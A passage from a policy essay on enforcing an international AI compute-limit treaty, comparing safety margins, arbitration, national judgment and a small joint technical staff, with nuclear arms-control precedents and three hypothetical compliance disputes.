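Treaty drafters might avoid most of this with better rules. They could write the twelve-month, line-of-descent count into the treaty from the start, but the count would have to follow a single line. If it included everyone's work on copies of a popular model, a hundred firms that each used 10²¹ FLOP would exhaust the allowance for the whole world. The drafters could also count the compute used to generate training data, regardless of who owned the model that produced it.

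These rules would settle much of the argument about wording but very little about the facts. Someone would still have to find out whether the twelve runs formed a chain and who wrote the contractor's solutions. The hospital with its made-up patient records might also exceed the limit. The hacking software would still be legal, because it adds nothing to a count of training FLOP.

A wide safety margin also helps, and is probably the easiest way to make an imperfect body good enough. Scher and colleagues set their main cap below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. If the danger begins at ten times the limit, a company that exceeds the limit by eight per cent has not created an emergency, and even a slow commission can deal with it at its next meeting.

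But the margin shrinks as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold margin lasts about 25 months, or just over a year at twice that pace. Scher and colleagues would ban the research that reduces the margin, so someone would have to police that research. Lower caps would also require monitoring smaller clusters, which are harder to find. For the hacking software, the margin hardly matters, because the old models are already in circulation and many took more compute to train than the treaty would now allow.

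### Arbitrators and national judgment

Arbitration would suit the twelve runs quite well. Once the company admitted that the runs formed a chain, the only remaining question would be what "training run" means. Each government could choose one arbitrator, those two could choose a third, and the panel might rule within a few months. Neither government would have to concede the point to the other. In the purchased-data case, the panel would need technical staff to compare the records. In the hacking-software case, it would have nothing to interpret, because the drafters never wrote a rule for it.

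Washington and Moscow did not let outside judges settle disputes under their nuclear treaties, and Washington and Beijing would probably not allow it under an AI agreement. They might find it easier to accept rulings that defined a term for future cases without finding either country in violation.

The other option is for each government to judge compliance itself, as the United States and Russia have done. This requires no shared secrets, and both governments would do it anyway for a large hidden data centre, relying on their own intelligence and deciding how to respond.

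Leaving each government to judge compliance for itself works badly in borderline cases. Each would be tempted to read the limit generously for its own companies and strictly for the other's. If Washington accepted twelve short runs from an American company, Beijing would have little reason to object to twenty from a Chinese one, and in practice the limit would soon become whatever the bolder side was doing. In the purchased-data case, the Chinese would have the training data and the Americans would have the logs, so both governments would publish confident accusations even though neither could get all the evidence without the other's help.

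### The case for having no body

Suppose the negotiators adopt the best of these substitutes by setting low caps, counting compute along lines of descent and putting inspectors in the large data centres. Any remaining borderline case should be small, because the margin absorbs it. Governments will handle large violations, which aren't borderline, through intelligence, threats and talks between leaders, as they did with the Krasnoyarsk radar. That leaves little for a standing body to do. It could not make an unwilling power cooperate, just as New START's body could not stop Russia from calling off its meeting. It would be one more place from which trade secrets could leak, and it would give each country a respectable way to delay the other's products. Legislators might also relax because they thought somebody was in charge.

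Much of this objection is right about a body meant mainly to catch cheats, and there is no good answer to it if either government wants to cheat on a large scale. But the three cases mostly require someone to compare checkpoints, match training data against a rival's logs and test a piece of software, and both governments have to believe the results. The governments could appoint people for each dispute as it arose, but they would then have to negotiate who could see which files while the accused company carried on, and each would suspect the other of choosing terms to suit the case. The START commission's delegations signed at least 56 agreements partly because they did not have to create a forum every time inspectors complained about a cover or an aeroplane.

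The hacking software is a more serious problem for the argument, because the case the argument leaves uncovered is large. An old model becomes far more dangerous without anyone having broken a rule, so there is no violator to threaten. If nobody has the authority to revise the treaty quickly, it can stop protecting the parties even though they all still comply with it.

The objection is still a good reason to keep the body small. A technical staff that could read files on company premises, answer agreed questions and halt a release for two weeks would do most of what these cases require. The governments would also need a forum, such as a consultative commission that met every month, where they could overrule the staff and turn provisional rulings into agreed statements. A large voting council would add less here than it did at the OPCW, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to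 let other countries decide what its leading companies may build. If the two governments will not give a joint staff even this much access, they will have to rely on a much lower cap and hope that scaffolding does not become a problem.
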